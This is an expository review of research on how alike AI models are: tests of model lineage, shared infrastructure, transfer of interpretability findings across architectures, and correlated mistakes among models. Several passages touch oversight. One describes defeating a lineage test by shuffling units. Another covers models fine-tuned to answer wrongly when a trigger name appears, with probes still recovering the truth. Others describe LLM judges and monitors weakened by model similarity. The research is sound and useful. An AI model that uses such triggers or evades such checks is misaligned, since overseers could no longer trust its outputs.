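Someone who has the weights of two models can test the null hypothesis that they were trained separately, each from its own random weights. If they were, the order of the units in a feed-forward layer is arbitrary, so unit 17 in one network should resemble unit 17 in the other no more than it resembles unit 500. This symmetry also makes it hard to merge separately trained models.

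The tester measures how similar the corresponding units of two networks are, then shuffles one network's units at random and measures again. If the original order gives a higher similarity than each of 999 shuffles, the p-value is 1/1,000. A tester who claims shared descent only at that level will be wrong about at most one in a thousand pairs of separately trained models.

A copier can defeat this simple version by shuffling the units before releasing the model, which leaves its outputs unchanged. The tester then needs a measure that doesn't depend on the units' order. The test also won't detect distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, if the new model started from its own random weights. A negative result would be correct, since the models share no weights, but it could mislead someone checking whether one developer had copied another's work.

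Often the tester can't see the weights. A company may pay a vendor to fine-tune a particular base model and receive only access to the finished product. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that Nikolic and colleagues developed for such cases in 2025, which compares the models' next-token predictions. The null hypothesis is that the suspect model does not derive from the candidate base. Control models known to be unrelated show how much agreement to expect if that hypothesis is true.

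Suppose the suspect model and the base model predict the same next token for 80 per cent of the prompts, while none of 99 control models agrees with the base on more than 70 per cent. In the simplest version of such a test, the p-value is 1/100. That may be enough to question one vendor, but a platform that screened 1,000 unrelated models at this threshold would expect about ten false alarms. Agreement could also be high without any shared weights if the suspect and the base trained on the same unusual data and the controls didn't. Extensive fine-tuning could hide a real relationship.

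Agreement between two models is also the same in both directions, so it can't show which model came first. An earlier method, MoTHer, links models whose weights are close together and determines which came first from the kurtosis of the weights, a measure of how much extreme values contribute to their spread.

Ogawa and colleagues find the direction without access to the weights, using the probabilities that a model gives to chosen answers. For each task, they compute

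δ(f → m) = average of (S_m − S_f)

where S_m is the mean log-probability per token that model m gives to the correct answers, and S_f is the same for model f. Fine-tuning on a task raises this score, and models made from the fine-tuned one tend to keep the increase.

For example, suppose a base model scores −2.0 on both legal and medical questions. Model A scores −1.2 on law and −2.0 on medicine, and model B scores −1.2 on both. B differs from A only in its medical score, which is 0.8 higher, as one would expect if B were A with further medical training. A is unlikely to be B's child, because its medical score would have had to fall. The method gives every possible parent-child link a weight based on such differences, then finds the tree with the largest total weight.

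Ogawa and colleagues tested their method on 25 trees they had made from three base models and seven tasks. It identified the right parent for 74 per cent of models when the test questions came from the actual fine-tuning data, compared with about 17 per cent for random guessing in a tree of seven models. With new examples from the same sources, it still did better on average than a method based on similar outputs.

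One wrong parent in four is impressive for a method that never looks at the weights, but far too many to support an accusation of theft. The test conditions were also favourable. The tester knew every task that anyone might have used for fine-tuning and had access to every model in the tree. The models in each tree shared the same training settings, and none was a merge. Families on Hugging Face rarely meet these conditions, and many commercial services don't return the probabilities that the method needs.

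### When products share a service

Even a perfect record of which models descend from which would not show which products depend on the same running service. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) describes the chain of suppliers behind a typical AI product. The company that runs an app may get its answers from a model provider, which rents computers from a cloud company, and other firms may handle data or monitoring. Companies often leave these dependencies undocumented, so the public can't tell in advance which products would fail together.

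Products that rely on the same service can be much more likely to fail together. Suppose ten products are each unavailable 1 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, all ten are unavailable at once 0.01¹⁰ of the time, or practically never. If every failure comes from one service that they all use, they are all unavailable at once 1 per cent of the time. Each product is equally reliable in both cases, but a clinic that keeps a second assistant as a backup gains no protection from these failures if both assistants use that service.

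With open weights, the backup can be the same model from a second provider, but that provider must also run on separate infrastructure. Hopkins and colleagues note that nearly all AI products depend on infrastructure companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, so one data centre failure may take down two model providers. Users of a closed model may have to switch to a different model, which can be expensive because developers often build an application around one model's quirks and have to rework it for another.

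## Comparisons of internals: whether findings about one model hold for others

In fine-tuned versions of one base model, weights in the same position usually play the same role, but most pairs of models lack this correspondence. A researcher who works out how Llama 3 8B performs a task will want to know how much of the explanation holds for a Qwen or Gemma model, which has a similar design but weights that another company trained from a random start. If nothing carried over, interpretability research, which explains a network's behaviour by its internal computation, would have to start again with every base model.

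### Induction heads

The best-known mechanism in transformers is a pair of attention heads that continues a repeated sequence. In the tokens "blue fork nine blue", "fork" followed the first "blue", so it is a good guess for the next token. A transformer can make that guess in three steps.

1. In an early layer, a head at each position attends to the position just before it and copies that token's identity. The vector at "fork" now also records that "blue" came before it.
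2. In a later layer, another head works at the last position, the repeated "blue". Its query matches any position whose predecessor was "blue", so it attends to "fork".
3. The same head copies the token it has found, which raises the score of "fork" as the next token.

The later head is the induction head. An attention network with one layer can't do this, because one layer has to record each token's predecessor before a head in a later layer can search that record. The particular tokens don't matter, so the same two heads can continue a surname, a line of code or a random string.

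*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) analysed 34 transformers. In models of every size with more than one layer, induction heads formed early in training, during a short phase in which the models also became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. When a change to the architecture made the heads form at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed to match. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced this ability. For large models with feed-forward layers, the evidence that induction heads account for most of the ability was only correlational.

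*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later repeated the removal test on a task with synthetic token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights did no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, made little difference.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) partly explains why separately trained transformers keep developing induction heads. It proves that when a simplified transformer is trained on a minimal version of the task, its weights stay within a 19-dimensional subspace of all possible weights. In the paper's experiments, only three of those dimensions accounted for the head's appearance. The time it took to appear grew with the square of the context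 length. Full-sized models may behave differently.

A researcher who moves to another model knows what kind of head to look for but has to search for its location again. The order of the heads in a layer is arbitrary, as it is for feed-forward units, so nothing in the design assigns a function to head 5 rather than head 12. *HydraHead* (2026) measured how much each of the 448 query heads in Qwen3-1.7B contributes to finding information in long texts. Only 29 were critical, and they were scattered, with ten layers containing both a critical head and several replaceable ones.

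### Neurons and features

Individual neurons, the units inside feed-forward layers, match poorly even between models that differ only in their random start. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared every pair of neurons across five such models on 100 million tokens. Only 1 to 5 per cent of the neurons were universal, meaning that they had counterparts that consistently responded to the same inputs. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that removing universal neurons significantly increases the loss, and that more than 80 per cent of them are still universal at later points in training.

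The match is poor partly because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which another network may divide up differently. Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders, small extra networks that rewrite a model's internal vector for each token as a sum of a few features from a list much longer than the vector. They hope that each feature stands for one thing, such as a French word or a closing bracket.

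The features found in a model depend partly on the autoencoder used to find them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random initial weights. Only 30 per cent of the features recurred. Since autoencoders trained on the same model can differ this much, a failure to match features between two models is weak evidence that the models differ.

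Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that recur from run to run carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the model's vectors and preserve its predictions. The unstable features mostly respond to rare surface patterns. They change individually between runs but tend to lie in the same regions of the space, much as two people can draw different axes on the same sheet of paper.

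### Translating embeddings without paired texts

Search systems often use embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. Different models give the same text entirely different vectors. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, built vec2vec, which learns to translate one model's vectors into another's without being given both models' vectors for any text.

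The translation method trains on a million vectors from each model, computed from different texts. Small networks map both sets into a shared space, and from there into either model's own space. Training favours translations that another network can't distinguish from genuine vectors, that return to the original vector when translated back, and that preserve the similarities among texts. The method can work only if the two sets of vectors have nearly the same shape.

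Jha and colleagues tested each translated vector by finding the closest of 8,192 genuine vectors. The closest vector belonged to the right text 99 per cent of the time for translations from a model called Granite to one called GTR, and 84 per cent of the time from GTR to a model called E5. On hospital records, which are unlike the training text, these figures fell to 60 and 1 per cent respectively.

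One pair, GTE and Stella, scored 100 per cent on both kinds of text, but on the ordinary text they also scored 100 per cent without any translation. Both models are built on BERT, so they probably started from the same trained weights and still have much the same coordinates, which would explain their result. Granite and GTR are built on different base models, so they are a better test of whether separate training leads to similar geometry. They do show a similarity, but it is much less reliable on unfamiliar text.

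The practical risk is to privacy, because someone who steals a database of vectors may be able to recover the topics of the original documents without knowing which model made the vectors.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that such similarities arise because networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different media are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave. The hypothesis treats images and texts as shadows of the same world, which larger models recover more fully.

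The main measure of similarity uses 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, it compares two lists: the ten other pictures that a vision model places closest to it, and the ten other captions that a language model places closest to its caption. If three picture-caption pairs appear on both lists, the score for that picture is 0.3, and the overall score is the average over all pictures. Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher when compared with vision models. Among 78 vision models compared on pictures alone, the more capable ones were more alike.

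Some of the evidence turned out to depend on how researchers measure similarity. A common alternative is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the pairwise similarities at once and equals 1 when they match. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that wider models get higher scores even if they have nothing in common. For independent random vectors with d entries, compared on n inputs, CKA comes to roughly

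(d/n)/(1 + d/n)

With 4,096 entries and 1,024 inputs, that is 0.8. Deeper models have a similar advantage because researchers usually report the best score among all pairs of layers, and more layers give more chances of a high score.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which caption goes with which picture and counting only the similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. The correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between ability and shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are close together but not on the distances between them, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

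Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubted the neighbour evidence too. In a collection of 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours may be only loosely related to it, because the collection has nothing closer. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, but the overlap between models working in the same medium stayed stable. They also found that the rise in overlap with language ability levels off for recent models.

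Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) later tried to reconcile the studies in *From Plato to Aristotle*, arguing that the studies apply tests of different strength. Matching ten nearest neighbours out of 15 million items is far stricter than matching ten out of 1,024, and the overlap is nearly stable if the number of neighbours grows with the collection. They also trace part of Gröger and colleagues' result to correcting the best score over all layers. At a fixed layer, the corrected CKA still rises with model size, so whether models converge on distances remains open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) had argued that relations among items converge globally as well as locally, but Shi and colleagues found that its global measure mostly repeats the overlap of single nearest neighbours.

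These findings do not settle why models are alike. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming but reports no consensus on what models converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues against inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations. A more mundane explanation is that models share designs and training data. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models had an average CKA of 0.864 before training and 0.612 after it. Because CKA depends heavily on width and sample size, this result is better evidence that shared design alone can produce a high score than that training makes models less alike.

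The dispute matters less for research on language models than it may seem. The largest losses occurred between pictures and text, whereas two language models both work with text and usually share much of their training data. They can be similar enough for findings about one to hold for the other even if the Platonic explanation is wrong.

### Same data, different design

Researchers can test how much of the similarity comes from the architecture by changing it and keeping the training data the same. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia, a transformer with 160 million weights, with Mamba, a recurrent network with 130 million. Both models were trained on the same public text collection with the same tokenizer. For each autoencoder feature in Pythia, the researchers looked for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most closely with it over a million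 tokens.

| Where they looked for the match | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| A second autoencoder on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| A Pythia model with another random seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Most of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 appears even when the model stays the same. Changing the random seed lowers the score by another 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by only 0.02 more. That last figure may slightly understate the effect of architecture, because Mamba has 24 layers to Pythia's 12 and so offered twice as many features to match. Even so, the effect is evidently small. Neurons, unlike features, hardly matched at all. Matching features tend to occur at the same relative depth, so a feature from Pythia's sixth layer is most likely to appear around Mamba's twelfth.

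The closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to one word, suffix or punctuation mark. Features for broader themes usually correlated between 0.3 and 0.8. This limits safety research, since a concept such as deception is unlikely to be simple.

*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, 2026) also found no systematic divergence between Mamba and a smaller Pythia model, with 99.98 per cent of Mamba's features near the aligned end of the scale. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 30 per cent overlap between two autoencoders on one model, so the measure is probably too lenient to add much evidence.

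Circuits differ more than features do. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models of seven designs on the same recall task. The input is a list of keys and values, such as "A 2 C 3 F 9", followed by one of the keys again, and the model has to give that key's value. The team changed the key in the list, which made the model answer wrongly, then restored the internal vector from the unchanged input at one position, just after the first layer. If restoring it at the value corrects the answer, the model had stored the key there, as induction requires. If restoring it corrects the answer only at the repeated key, the first layer had already looked up the value.

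| Design | Undisturbed | Key changed | Restored at value | Restored at repeated key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

The numbers are the probabilities, in per cent, that the largest models of each design assigned to the right answer. Based, which alternates short convolutions (layers that mix each token with its nearest predecessors) with linear attention, solves the task in two steps, as a transformer does. Mamba and DeltaNet solve it in one layer, so a search for a transformer's two-layer circuit would find nothing at the expected place, although both models answer correctly most of the time.

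More abstractly, Mamba's method still resembles induction. Arora and colleagues found that a short convolution inside the Mamba layer links each key to the value that follows it, and the recurrent part then retrieves that value. Wang and colleagues found the same arrangement in the pretrained Mamba, except that it stores the pair one token later than they had expected. On another recall task, where keys and values need not be adjacent, Mamba without its convolutions did learn the two-layer method.

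### Moving tools between models

Methods for studying one model's internals are easier to reuse on another model than the findings they produce. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three methods developed for transformers on the recurrent networks Mamba and RWKV. Their closest comparison was between a Mamba model and a transformer, each with about 3 billion weights and trained on the same data.

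One method uses a steering vector, which researchers make by averaging a model's internal vectors over answers that show some behaviour and subtracting the average for answers that don't. They then add this vector to the model's internal vectors as it runs. Steering shifted the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in the transformer, and had little effect on flattery in either. Another method, the tuned lens, translates the vectors in middle layers into provisional next-token predictions. It worked on both recurrent designs.

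The third method was the probe, a simple formula trained to extract a fact from a model's internal vectors. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes trained only on prompts with "Alice" could still recover the right answer from the vectors when the model's output was wrong. All three methods rely mainly on a vector that passes through the network and is added to by each layer, which Mamba and RWKV also have.

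A trained probe or steering vector is much less portable. Suppose one model uses the first entry of its vector for politeness and the second for French, while another does the reverse. A politeness probe from the first model would detect French in the second. Often the vectors don't even have the same length. According to *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the researcher has to fit a map between the models first, using texts given to both. If h_A and h_B are the two models' vectors for the same text and a fitted matrix M gives h_A ≈ Mh_B, then a probe w from model A scores that text as

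w · h_A ≈ w · (Mh_B) = (Mᵀw) · h_B

so Mᵀw is the probe to use in model B. A steering vector needs a matrix fitted in the other direction, from A to B.

Vectors taken from one model can often be transferred to another in the same family. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) steered Llama 3 8B with vectors from models of 1 and 3 billion weights, in most cases with similar effects. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved vectors that change the language of a reply from a 2-billion-weight Gemma model to a 9-billion-weight one, where they worked well for some languages and poorly for others. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds that the representations of language and vision models approximately match after a rotation, which would make it easier to find maps between models. A transferred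 lie detector would still need testing on the new model before anyone relied on it.

### Mixtures of experts and hybrids

Current model designs have already changed enough to affect these tools. In a mixture of experts, most feed-forward neurons are idle for any given token, so an explanation has to cover the router's choice as well as what the chosen experts do. *RouterInterp* (2026) uses sparse-autoencoder features to explain that choice. This is promising because a router usually applies a single matrix to the token's vector, so its choice depends only on information that a matrix can extract.

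Mixture-of-experts designs may make models easier to interpret. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that neurons in experts respond to fewer unrelated concepts than neurons in ordinary feed-forward layers, and proposed analyzing whole experts as units.

In hybrid models, which combine attention layers with linear-attention layers, an account based on attention alone leaves out a necessary part of the mechanism. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave Qwen3.5 and IBM's Granite 4.0 models a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. Attention retrieved the value, as earlier research suggested it would. But switching off only the first linear-attention layer reduced accuracy to 5 per cent or less, even with every attention layer intact.

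The linear layers also determine which key the model looks up. In Qwen3.5-9B, Zeng and colleagues recorded the output of three linear layers on a question about one key and inserted it while the model processed a question about another. The model then gave the answer to the first question in 99 per cent of cases. When they removed the output of those layers instead, accuracy stayed at 100 per cent because later attention layers made up for the loss. A researcher who tried only removal and checked only the answers would have concluded that these layers were irrelevant.

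The same role exists in both families, although Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet and Granite uses Mamba-2. Substituting Qwen's layers for the relevant ones in Granite restored accuracy to between 92 and 94 per cent, without any change to either model's weights. This result concerns only one artificial task. In larger Qwen models, the role was spread over a chain of blocks, so the arrangement changes with size even within a family.

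### What safety research gains from uniformity

A shared design lets researchers write a tool once and run it on models from many developers. They can check within days whether a mechanism found in Llama also exists in Qwen. A finding that holds up in several such checks is a reasonable starting hypothesis for a closed model that probably has attention layers too. Researchers would still need to inspect that model, because the mechanism's location, strength and exact form may differ.

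Because most large language models are transformers, it is easy to mistake a fact about transformers for a fact about language models in general. If twenty transformers show the same result because they share a design, their agreement is weaker evidence about other architectures than it seems. Testing a single recurrent network trained on the same data can be more informative than testing another ten transformers.

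If new models moved away from the transformer, much of what researchers know about features would probably still apply, as would the methods that need only a running vector. Less of their knowledge of circuits would carry over, because attention weights show directly which earlier tokens a head drew on, while a recurrent layer blends those tokens into one state. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, lists questions that earlier work on transformers has not addressed, including how such states store and update information and how to trace causes through them.

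Many open models already have linear-attention layers, so that loss has begun. Developers could limit it by testing their monitoring tools on a small version of a new design before training the large one.

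## Comparisons of answers: whether different models make the same mistakes

Someone who asks a second chatbot to check the first expects the two to make mistakes on different questions. That protection is weak in a monoculture, where many decision-makers use the same or very similar models. People usually worry that a monoculture will lead to a rare disaster, such as a disease that destroys a whole crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that a shared algorithm can also do harm under ordinary conditions, even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces.

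### A better algorithm that leaves both firms worse off

In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank the applicants with its own evaluator or use an algorithm that gives every user the same ranking. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes its highest-ranked applicant still available.

Suppose the applicants are Ana, Ben and Carl, who are worth 10, 1 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. The Mallows model, a standard formula for imperfect rankings, makes the probability of a ranking proportional to φ^(−d), where d is the number of pairs in the wrong order. A larger φ means more accuracy. With φ = 2, each of the firms' evaluators puts Ana first 57.1 per cent of the time, while the algorithm, with φ = 2.2, does so 60.2 per cent of the time. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

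| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 4.78 | 4.68 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 4.99 | 4.74 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then gets 4.74, less than the 4.78 it would get if both used their own evaluators. The shared ranking puts Ana last 12.4 per cent of the time, and then neither firm hires her. With two independent evaluators she has a second chance, and both firms miss her 11.6 per cent of the time.

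Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem needs two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, then for any evaluators there is an algorithm more accurate than they are that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them worse off. The Mallows model always meets both conditions. The Plackett–Luce model, another standard formula, never meets the first, and sharing a ranking makes no difference under it.

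The losses in these examples are small. In markets the size of the one above, the loss is under 1 per cent. In an example by Kleinberg and Raghavan with three firms and four applicants, the average value is 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another of their examples, the loss is about 4 per cent. If the algorithm is much better than the evaluators, everyone gains. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a tight bound on the loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare there. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that welfare can improve greatly when firms act strategically on the algorithm's output instead of just following it. The theorem shows that harm is possible, but the size of the harm depends on how often real models make mistakes together.

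### Agreement on wrong answers

Two accurate models often agree just because both are right, so the informative cases are those where both are wrong. If both choose at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question, they pick the same one a third of the time.

Language models give the same wrong answers much more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the average was 42.3 per cent, whereas random choice would have given 12.7 per cent.

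Kim and colleagues then used regression to find which pairs of models agree most. The table gives the estimated change in agreement, in percentage points. The last row adds up their coefficients for each model's accuracy and for the combination.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same architecture | +7.6 | no data |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

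Models of similar size also agreed more. The result for architecture is hard to interpret because many open models with the same architecture are fine-tuned from one base model, so the 7.6 points may partly reflect shared weights. The result for accuracy is more troubling for anyone who wants a second opinion, since people most want to combine the best models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure, which also uses the probabilities that models give to each option:

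κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if they answered independently. If both give the right answer a probability of 0.7 on average and each question has four options, expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3/3, or 0.52. If they actually agree 64 per cent of the time, κ is (0.64 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.25. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model only with models from other developers in its group, and found that mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups.

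Similarity between models matters when one language model is used to grade another, which is common practice. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67 per cent of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama scored 51 per cent on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 per cent. All nine judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

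Kim and colleagues attribute this to judges relying on their own answers. Such a judge marks a mistake as correct if it would have made the same one, and marks a right answer as wrong if it would have answered differently. In their tests, judges therefore overrated weaker models, especially those from the judge's own developer, and underrated stronger ones. The researchers recommend checking each pairing of judge and model against questions with known answers.

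### Hard questions and hidden similarity

Some of this similarity may come from the questions. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and two models each answer 95 per cent of the easy ones and 45 per cent of the hard ones correctly. Each scores 70 per cent. Calculated from those scores alone, the share of questions that both get right or both get wrong would be 58 per cent (0.7² + 0.3²). The true share is 70.5 per cent, even if the models' only similarity is that the same questions are hard for both.

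Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, analysed both leaderboards again with a baseline that allows for difficulty. Their formula comes from item response theory, which psychologists use to study exams:

P(correct) = Φ(aθ + d)

θ is a model's ability, d sets how easy the item is, a sets how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the result into a probability. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so the baseline also allows for tempting wrong options. The correlations beyond this baseline were much smaller than those in the earlier studies, and some turned slightly negative. Nikhil Garg worked on both this study and the one by Kim and colleagues, so this isn't a quarrel between rival camps.

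The new baseline estimates difficulty from the same models it compares, so it can miss their similarity when they are all alike. Jo and colleagues showed this with 57 small models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees and tend to make similar predictions. The forests looked independent when analysed alone, because the formula attributed their shared mistakes to difficult cases. Their similarity became visible only when the researchers added other kinds of model. OpenAI's models on HELM showed the same pattern.

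Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. They could not determine whether HELM's models form a monoculture. Among models on Hugging Face, they found two clusters that matched developers and model families better than subject specialities, which is evidence of some real monoculture.

The baseline should depend on the purpose of the comparison. A hospital that uses one model to check another needs the raw rate at which both give the same wrong answer, because a shared mistake is just as dangerous to the patient even if a tempting wrong option fully explains it. Someone investigating whether developers' shared methods cause the mistakes needs to allow for the difficulty of the questions, preferably by measuring it on people instead of on the models.

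### Forecasts of real events

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training raised it to 0.78. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters and concludes that the three models act as a single forecaster with noise.

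The correlation can't support that conclusion by itself, because both errors in a pair are calculated from the same outcome. Two forecasters who ignored the questions and each tossed a coin to choose between 40 and 60 per cent would share no information or bias, but their errors would still be highly correlated. If half the events happened, the outcomes would have a variance of 0.25 and each set of forecasts would have a variance of 0.01, so the errors would have a correlation of 0.25/0.26, or 0.96. The comparison with people would need to use the same kind of question and the same calculation.

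All three models overestimated the chance that the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is Spiro's better evidence that they share a fault. Spiro found no clear sign that this bias had spread to Metaculus's human forecasters after ChatGPT appeared, but the test had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

### Metaphors, mottos and product descriptions

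Models can't be compared by their mistakes on requests with no right answer, so *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar their responses were. The study gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots, and collected 50 responses to each request from every model. It turned the responses into vectors and compared their directions, with 1 meaning the same direction. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o shared whole phrases when describing iPhone cases, including "Elevate your iPhone with our".

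Responses to unrelated requests had similarity scores of only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any sensible answers to the same request would be far more alike than that. They examined pairs of responses from the original study that answered one request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8, the main threshold for repetition. In one of the original tests, 61 per cent of all pairs exceeded it. Those pairs came from the same model, so the comparison isn't exact, but some excess similarity apparently remains.

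In the original study's best-known example, models were asked for a metaphor about time, and Jiang and colleagues saw two clusters of responses, one around rivers and one around weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 of those responses by content and found rivers in 90.2 per cent and weaving in 3.3 per cent. Their count corrects the original description but, if anything, makes the models look more repetitive.

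People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that does the same may just reflect human writing. Neither study has a usable set of human responses to settle this. The most direct evidence that the homogeneity is real comes from a study mentioned by Kim and colleagues, in which Wenger and Kenett (2025) found that language models' responses on creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do.

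### Rejected by every system

Employers that use similar models may all reject the same person. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) introduced a measure of the extent to which separate systems fail the same individuals. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) describes the Bommasani results as support for the idea that systems with shared components, such as a pretrained model or training data, exclude the same people more often. Toups and colleagues (2023) extended the Bommasani work to deployed systems and also reported homogeneous outcomes. Regulators have also taken up the concern about correlated decisions.

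Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If all the firms used one model, 75 per cent of applicants would get no interview. If 20 firms each ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent, would get none. When the 20 firms each used a different language model, about 20 per cent got none. That isn't necessarily unfair, since some of these résumés may have suited the job badly, and 20 perfect judges would all reject the same 75 per cent.

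Some applicants benefited when firms shared a model. In a version where each firm could hire one person, applicants who found jobs got employers they liked better when all firms used the same model. Peng and Garg had predicted this in 2024, reasoning that an applicant at the top of a shared ranking gets offers from many firms and can choose among them. A shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Sending 30 applications instead of one doubled an applicant's chance of a job under a shared model but multiplied it by seven when firms ranked at random. A person with time for only a few applications may therefore do better when firms share a model, unless the model wrongly ranks that person low.

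Exclusion by every system may be uncommon in practice. In *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025), Gorecki and Hardt tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the prompt, and found that the models were similar but that exclusion by all of them was rare. This doesn't contradict the hiring simulation, because three-quarters of applicants there failed at each firm, which made failing everywhere much more likely.

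### What makes the answers similar

Better models make more similar mistakes, and their greater accuracy alone does not explain this. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, and Goel and colleagues subtracted the agreement expected from accuracy, yet both found the same trend. Accuracy could still explain it indirectly, because models stop missing easy questions as they improve, and their remaining mistakes may be concentrated on questions with one very tempting wrong option. If three-quarters of wrong answers go to one option and the other two wrong options split the rest equally, independent models that both answer wrongly will agree 59 per cent of the time, almost exactly the HELM average. The results of Jo and colleagues support this explanation, but Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which is evidence against it.

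Shared design is probably a minor cause of shared mistakes. Nearly all the models in these comparisons are transformers, so measuring the effect of the architecture requires comparing them with a model of another design. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues concluded that switching to an architecture such as Mamba may not be enough to make mistakes more diverse. This fits Wang, Ge and colleagues' finding that a transformer and a Mamba model trained on the same text had internal features almost as similar as those of two transformers.

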